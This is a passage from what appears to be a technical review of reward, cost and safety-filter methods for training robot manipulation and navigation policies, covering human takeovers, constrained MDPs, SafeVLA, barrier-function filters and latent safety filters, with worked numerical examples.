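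The program then uses the takeover as a preference. The person's action a_h should be worth more than the action a_π that the policy would have taken in the same state. A network called the critic estimates the future reward Q of each action. The correction is the amount by which the critic wrongly favours the policy's action:

$$A=\max\big(Q(s,a_\pi)-Q(s,a_h),\,0\big)$$

The algorithm subtracts a growing share of this amount from the critic's training targets over the poor segment, reaching the full amount at the end. If the critic scores the policy's action at 0.7 and the person's at 0.5, the correction grows from 0.01 to 0.2. If the critic already scores the person's action higher, the targets stay the same. Separately, training moves the policy towards the person's action at the moment of takeover and away from its own.

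Average success on five real-robot tasks rose from 58.0% with an existing method that also uses takeovers to 82.5%, while the share of training steps in which a person controlled the robot fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. The largest improvement was in moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. The credit correction seems to matter a great deal, since removing it on a block-insertion task lowered success after 30 minutes of training from 90% to 60%.

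The corrections may be too strong. In the poor segments, the original critic's estimates were on average 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the reward that followed. The corrected estimates were 0.04 to 0.15 lower than that reward, and in four of the five tasks they were further off than the originals. However, a person helped earn that reward, so a lower estimate may be appropriate for a policy acting alone.

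Liu and colleagues measured the quality of motion only to check that their detector worked. The segments it marked had less direct paths and deviated more from the demonstrations than normal segments did. They didn't report whether the final policies moved more directly. However, their definition of success includes some aspects of quality. For example, an object had to be stable on the plate after release, and the robot had to pick up a banana without disturbing the other objects too much.

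This method can learn implicit criteria that progress scores miss, because people can take over for any reason. If an operator steps in as the arm nears the bowl, the policy learns from the operator's detour even if predicted progress never fell. But the credit correction wouldn't apply to the arm's approach, because the progress model wouldn't score any of it as poor.

### Withholding reward when a match is uncertain

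Progress models often give high scores to scenes that look almost right. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this by rewarding the robot only when its behaviour closely matches a known success. Its model compares short video clips and learned to do so from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. For a new robot task, it needs one successful demonstration as a reference.

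During training, the model compares the robot's latest clip with every clip in the reference and finds the best match. The position of that match in the demonstration becomes the new progress estimate, but only if the similarity score is high enough. Some movements are easier to match than others, so each reference clip j has its own threshold:

$$\delta_j=m_j-0.5$$

Here m_j is the highest score that the clip reaches when the model compares the reference with itself. The robot receives a reward of 1 each time a sufficiently certain match shows more progress than it had reached before, and 0 otherwise. If the match is uncertain, the progress estimate does not change.

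Yang and colleagues used this reward to improve a VLA on four real-robot tasks. The table shows successes out of 30 attempts after 90 training rollouts with each reward.

| Task | Before training | Reward only for success | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass a container between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

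In the container-passing task, Robometer's frequent rewards worked less well than a single reward at the end, so more feedback doesn't help if it is unreliable. In the folding task, random exploration rarely produced a complete fold, and RARM's credit for partial progress was much more useful than a reward for success alone.

With the threshold, a failed fold earned half as much reward as a successful one. Without it, the failed fold earned almost twice as much. The other progress models, scored by the same rule but without a threshold, gave the failed fold 82–97% of the successful fold's reward. This comparison covers only one pair of rollouts. Half the reward is still a lot for a failure, although some of it may be fair credit for a fold that started well.

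Yang and colleagues measured only success in these experiments. They acknowledge that the model may miss grasp stability, force and small changes in contact. In rollout C, the falling bowl might make a clip unfamiliar enough to lose its reward. But as with Dream2Reward, the reward could resume while the bowl was still lying on its side, and a harmless but unusual movement could reduce the reward just as much.

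It's also unclear whether the threshold would prevent wrong-object failures. In another experiment, RARM still worked when the reference video showed an object with a different colour, shape and texture. This makes demonstrations easier to reuse, but a model that tolerates such differences might also accept a stack made with the wrong cube.

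## Treating safety as a limit instead of a penalty

When a collision only lowers the reward, a policy can make up for it by finishing more tasks or finishing them sooner. A designer who doesn't want that trade can leave collisions out of the reward and count them in a separate signal, called the cost. Training then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit.

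### Reward and cost as separate totals

Researchers call this setup a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) cite Altman (1999) for the framework and present a way to train neural-network policies within it. They argue that it is often easier to specify a reward and some constraints than to design a single reward that produces the right behaviour. Their example is an industrial arm learning to assemble a new product, where some of the movements it tries could damage the factory or hurt people nearby.

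A CMDP adds a cost C and a limit d to the usual reward:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

J is the expected return, and J_C is the same quantity computed with costs in place of rewards. If there are several constraints, each can have its own cost and limit.

In the cup task, C could be 1 at the step when the bowl falls and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, J_C is then the share of rollouts in which the robot knocks over the bowl. With γ at 0.99, a fall at step 200 counts as only 0.13, so a limit on the discounted cost allows more accidents if they happen late.

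### A fast policy and a careful one

Suppose a fast policy earns an average reward of 10 and knocks over the bowl in 10% of attempts, while a careful one earns 8 and knocks it over in 2%. Their costs are 0.10 and 0.02, and the designer sets the limit d at 0.05.

With a fixed penalty for each fall, the better policy depends on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty per fall | Fast policy | Careful policy |
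|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Any penalty below 25 selects the fast policy, which breaks the limit. Any penalty above 25 selects the careful one, which stays well below it. The constrained problem has a better solution, which is to choose between the two at random before each attempt. If p is the share of fast attempts, the cost reaches the limit when

$$0.10\,p+0.02\,(1-p)=0.05$$

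This gives p = 0.375. Using the fast policy 37.5% of the time earns 8.75 on average, 0.75 more than always being careful. A penalty of exactly 25 doesn't single out this mixture, because every mixture earns 7.5 once the penalty is subtracted.

The limit's meaning also doesn't depend on the reward. If the designer doubles all the task rewards, the penalty that separates the two policies rises from 25 to 50, but d still stands for a bowl falling in one attempt in twenty.

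Training methods usually find the right trade-off by adjusting a penalty as they go. They use the Lagrangian, a function that combines reward and cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier λ works as a penalty on each unit of cost. The policy changes to increase L, and after each policy update the algorithm changes λ as well:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

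Here α is a step size. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and violations are penalized more heavily. When the policy is below the limit, λ falls and reward regains influence over the policy.

In the example, λ starts at 0 and the fast policy scores higher. Its cost is 0.05 over the limit, so λ grows by 0.05α per update until it passes 25. The careful policy then scores higher, and because its cost is 0.03 under the limit, λ shrinks by 0.03α per update. For λ to stay near 25, the algorithm has to use the fast policy for three of every eight updates, which is the same 37.5%. But a developer who stops training gets one policy or the other, and the fast one breaks the limit. A neural network can learn behaviour between the two extremes, which makes the switching less abrupt, but λ may still oscillate.

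### What an average permits

In 1,000 attempts, the mixed policy knocks over about 50 bowls and still satisfies the constraint. The CMDP does not rule out a fall in any single attempt. The best policy also tends to use up the whole allowance, so here it knocks over more bowls than the careful policy would.

An average can also hide how violations are distributed across rollouts. Suppose the cost counts each step in which the arm presses against something. Over 1,000 rollouts, 50 such steps in a single rollout give the same average as one such step in each of 50 rollouts.

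Setting d to zero would express a constraint that must always hold, but neither policy in the example would satisfy it. Such a constraint is also hard to verify, because a robot that completes 100 attempts without a fall could still have a true fall rate of around 3%.

The method that Achiam and colleagues developed tries to keep the policy near the limit throughout training, not only at the end. Each update picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost of at most d. The predictions are approximate, so the guarantee leaves room for error:

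$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

δ limits how far one update can move the policy, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost in any one state. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. That is a weak guarantee for a robot arm, though the actual excess may be far smaller. Achiam and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots.

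### Where the cost comes from

A simulator is the easiest source of safety costs because it records every contact. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses programs that detect five kinds of unsafe event in a simulated home. One detects when the robot is stuck in a corner. It gives a step a cost of 1 if the robot has just collided and few of the points around it are reachable. Another detects collisions with an object that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. The other three detect damage to fragile objects near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

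People can label violations that a simulator can't reproduce. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) trains a classifier on frames hand-labelled for whether sweets had spilled out of an open bag, so that the robot can recognise a spill without a person watching.

Labelling every frame takes a lot of work, so *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) labels only whether anything unsafe happened during a rollout. A VLM scores each frame from 0 to 1 on several questions, and the method adds up the scores using fixed weights. For navigation, the weights are 5 each for distance to the nearest obstacle and current contact, 4 for movement towards an obstacle, 3 for room to manoeuvre and 2 for hidden obstacles. A simple statistical fit to the rollout labels then determines which totals count as unsafe.

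This fit labels every frame of an unsafe rollout as unsafe. In rollout C, where the robot knocks over the bowl on the way to the shelf, that includes the frames before the accident. The fit has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't memorise these wrong labels, but they may still shift the boundary between safe and unsafe.

A designer may not know all the constraints in advance. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer them from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) defines its target as the implicit constraints that experts follow. The usual argument assumes the reward is known. If a straight path to the shelf would earn more reward, but every demonstrator goes around the bowl, something about the straight path must be forbidden.

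*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) found that constraints learned this way can carry over to agents with different bodies or rewards. This is an advantage over copying the demonstrators' movements, since another arm might need a different path around the same bowl.

The inference depends on a correct reward. Demonstrators might go around the bowl out of habit, or because steering the arm along the straight path is awkward, and the method could then forbid harmless movements. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports such a failure in complex manipulation tasks, where one existing method restricted the policy so much that it could no longer do the task. The paper's method, SafeQIL, reduced safety costs by 30% to 92% compared with training without constraints.

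### SafeVLA

Zhang and colleagues applied the Lagrangian method to a VLA that controls a mobile robot with an arm. The robot has to find an object in a simulated home, pick up an object in front of it, or do both in sequence. The starting policy, SPOC, had learned by imitation.

Each update uses two estimates for every action. The reward advantage A_r shows how much more reward followed than expected, and the cost advantage A_c shows the same for cost. The policy learns from a combination of the two:

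$$A=\frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}$$

When λ is close to 0, training optimizes almost only the task reward. When λ is 1, reward and cost count equally. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from becoming too large as λ grows.

The limit was 20% of the number of safety violations per attempt that FLaRe, an existing method, reached when trained for task success alone. In the navigation task, FLaRe had about 11.6 violations per attempt during training, so the limit was about 2.3. With the limit in place, violations fell below that level within roughly the first million of 15 million training steps and stayed there.

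The table shows success rates and average costs on test tasks. In the middle row, the same costs enter the reward as penalties.

| Training | Find object | Pick up object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Costs as penalties | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| Limit on cost (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

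SafeVLA had the highest success rate and the lowest safety cost of the three on every task. The penalties reduced success on two tasks and didn't reduce cost on the pick-up task. Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of fixed penalties, and none that satisfied the limit matched the success rate of training with an adjustable multiplier.

SafeVLA reports an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This figure matches the drop in total cost over the three tasks, so it mostly reflects the combined task, where costs are much larger. Another table in the paper gives SafeVLA's cost on that task as 9.0 instead of 8.1. If FLaRe's training cost was similar to its test cost, the limit was about 8.7, between those two values, so it is unclear whether the policy met it.

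Many of these violations involve driving, not handling objects. Collisions in corners account for 7.8 of FLaRe's total cost of 12.0, and SafeVLA reduced that to 0.5. The two types of violation closest to C are damage to fragile objects, which fell from 0.25 to 0.025, and knocking down precarious objects, which fell from 0.22 to 0.055.

Contact with dangerous equipment was higher than with FLaRe, at 0.065 versus 0.020, though still below the starting imitation policy's 0.218. Such events are rare, so the increase could be chance. But the training update adds all five costs together and compares the sum with a single limit, so fewer bumps into walls can offset more contact with a stove. A separate limit for dangerous equipment would prevent this.

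The costs also don't reflect severity. Each violation counts as 1, whether the robot brushes a door frame or knocks a knife off a counter. Zhang and colleagues chose this for simplicity and note that severity depends on the setting, since breaking glassware in a laboratory can be worse than dropping a cup at home.

Training needs situations in which violations can happen. A policy trained in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards had a cost of 5.0 on the navigation task instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell to 64.5%. A policy that satisfies its limit in training can also exceed it elsewhere. Changing the colours in the scenes raised the cost on the pick-up task from 0.4 to 1.8. The researchers also ran a pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles, but they report no success or violation rates for it.

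*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar approach to manipulation but predicts the costs with a video model. The model has one output for task reward and another for safety cost, and training limits the predicted cost of candidate actions. This lets the policy try many dangerous movements in prediction rather than on hardware, as long as the video model predicts their consequences correctly.

### Filtering actions during training

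A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and changes it if necessary. It can prevent accidents that a limit on the average would allow, including accidents during training.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, build theirs from a control barrier function. This is a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't, such as the distance from the robot to an obstacle. The filter allows a velocity v only if

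$$\nabla h(q)^{\top}v\ge-\alpha\,h(q)$$

The left side is how fast h changes as the robot moves from its position q, and α is a constant. If α is 2 per second, a gripper 10 centimetres from the bowl can approach it at up to 20 centimetres per second, but at 2 centimetres the maximum is 4 centimetres per second. If the policy proposes an approach speed of 30 centimetres per second when the gripper is 10 centimetres away, the filter reduces it to 20 and leaves any sideways motion unchanged.

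If the filter corrects every mistake silently, the policy has little reason to stop making them. Yang and colleagues therefore add a reward term that is negative whenever the filter has to step in:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(\nabla h^{\top}v+\alpha h,\,0\big)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert v-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1$$

The first part measures by how much the proposed velocity breaks the rule. The rest grows more negative as the proposed velocity moves away from the corrected one, but never goes below −1.

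The table compares the success rates of several versions on a simulated task in which a point has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The rates come from 1,000 random test environments.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

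Without the reward term, the policy depended on the filter and did worse than an ordinary policy once the filter was off. The reward term accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter. The last two rows differ more when training and testing include random disturbances to the motion (91.7% compared with 87.6%). The filter also prevented violations during training, which matters when the robot learns on real hardware.

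Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot to walk around obstacles and climb stairs, and it did both in the real world with no filter running. None of their tests involve manipulation. Their method also needs a formula for h. A formula based on distance would stop the arm from touching the bowl, even though a light touch does no harm.

Others keep the filter running when the robot is in use. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer of safety constraints to an existing VLA without retraining it, and argues that methods such as SafeVLA make safety depend on the policy's uncertain outputs. A manipulator's elbow can hit a bowl while its gripper stays clear, so *VLPSA* (2026) extends the filter to the whole arm. It checks a finite set of points on the arm's surface and adds a safety margin large enough to cover the gaps between them. The safety guarantee holds only if the arm's motors follow the commanded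 velocities closely.

### Spills and other failures that are hard to specify

There is no simple formula for the distance to a spill. By the time a camera shows sweets falling out of a bag, it may be too late for the robot to stop them. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore distinguish states in which a failure has already happened from states in which one can no longer be avoided.

Their method uses a world model, a network that predicts how its encoding z of the scene will change after an action. The failure classifier gives each encoding a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible. They then train a value function V in the world model's predictions:

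$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

z′ is the predicted next encoding, and V is the worst score the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as possible. Suppose a bowl is tilting but hasn't fallen, so ℓ is 0.5, and even the best action leads to a state whose value is −0.2. V is then −0.2, which marks the situation as unsafe before the bowl lands. Because V keeps the lowest score instead of adding scores up, later good behaviour can't cancel the failure.

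The robot normally follows its task policy. If the value V of the next predicted state is below a small positive threshold, a second policy, trained only to keep V high, takes over.

The test used a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, which is close to what one would want for the bowl. In one 28-step sequence, V was already negative at step 14, but the classifier detected the failure only at the end.

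The table covers 50 attempts with each method. The task policy learned from a reward that included a tuned penalty for toppling blocks. SQRL is a CMDP-style method that takes over when its estimated risk of a future violation is above a threshold.

| Method | Success without toppling | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
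| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 28% and 20% is only four attempts. The effect of halving SQRL's threshold is more striking, because it stopped the robot from finishing in most attempts and prevented only three more topplings. The latent filter is a much weaker safeguard than its name might suggest, since the arm still knocked over a block in one attempt in five.

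To test this on a real arm, the researchers recorded 1,300 rollouts with an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them. In the other 300, a person lifted the bag and spilled Skittles half the time. The researchers trained a task policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. This policy spilled Skittles from an open bag in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. The filter made no difference to a well-trained policy, which spilled a single Skittle in 15 attempts both with and without it.

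The filter still worked when the Skittles bag had a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar but the world model couldn't predict how they would move. They also point out that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model's training data must include some failures. Errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine, and the method offers no formal guarantee.

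### Using the value function to train a VLA

Tayal and Nambi object to the Lagrangian method because it constrains only the average cost and applies the same multiplier everywhere. In the cup task, a high λ could make the arm hesitant even when it is far from the bowl. They use a value function like the one above to choose the policy's training objective at each moment. If the value function predicts that the robot can stay safe after the policy's action, the update uses only the task reward. Otherwise, the update ignores the reward and pushes the action towards higher safety.

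The paper tests the method in five environments, including two SafeVLA tasks, and reports that it reduced safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. Only one of the five environments requires the robot to pick something up. In the fixed-arm environment, the arm only has to reach a position above a table.

The method still strengthens or weakens its safety updates depending on whether the average cost exceeds a set budget. It also relies heavily on the value function. If the bowl is out of view and the predicted value is high, the policy learns from the task reward with no penalty, whereas a Lagrangian would still apply one if another sensor registered the collision.

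### Caution and errors in the cost

In *ManiGuard*, much of the policies' apparent safety came from doing nothing. A low safety cost may likewise only mean that an attempt ended early, so *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests ways of choosing safer actions from SafeVLA policies, reports cost together with success and the length of each attempt.

Stopping is sometimes the right response. Zhang and colleagues tested policies on nearly impossible tasks. FLaRe had an average cost of 71.7 because it kept colliding with things, while SafeVLA had a cost of 2.2 and often stopped after a short search. Stopping early would be a fault if the robot could have finished the task, as in E, where it moves carefully but stops too soon.

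Errors in the cost signal can make a policy too careless or too cautious. Suppose the detector in the earlier example misses half of the falls. The measured cost of the fast policy drops from 0.10 to 0.05, so the policy appears to satisfy the limit, and training selects it for every attempt. The robot then knocks over the bowl twice as often as the designer allowed. If the detector misses some kinds of fall more than others, training may also shift the policy towards those kinds, much as it increased other faults that a reward model overrated.

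Suppose the detector catches every fall but also raises a false alarm in 4% of the attempts without a fall. The careful policy's measured cost rises from 0.02 to about 0.059, above the limit. A robot that never moves has a measured cost of 0.04. The best way to meet the limit is then to use the careful policy in about 52% of attempts and stand still in the rest, which lowers the average reward from 8.75 to about 4.2.

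A fixed penalty also works less well when the detector misses falls, but it handles these false alarms better. With a penalty of 40, the careful policy would still earn about 5.6 and standing still would earn −1.6, so the robot would keep working. A designer who uses a limit should therefore measure the detector's false-alarm rate before choosing d. If the rate is known and stable, the designer can correct for it simply by adding an allowance to the limit.

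### Limits and matters of degree

Limits suit execution quality less well than safety, because quality is a matter of degree. If the robot must release the cup from no higher than 5 centimetres, the limit does not reward the policy for releasing it from lower. A limit on the average release height is worse, because the robot could satisfy it by releasing most cups from 1 centimetre and about a fifth of them from 20.

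It's also hard to choose a limit for many aspects of quality. People can say how often they would tolerate a broken bowl, but few could say how much jerkiness is acceptable. Setting a separate limit for each criterion makes it more likely that no policy can satisfy them all. A reward term for releasing objects from a lower height or moving more smoothly encourages improvement over the whole range. It needs a weight but no cut-off.

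This suggests keeping progress and most aspects of quality in the reward and using costs for events that people want to keep rare. Some measurements, such as grip force, belong in both. A gentler grip could earn slightly more reward as long as it holds the cup, and any force that would crack the cup counts as a violation.
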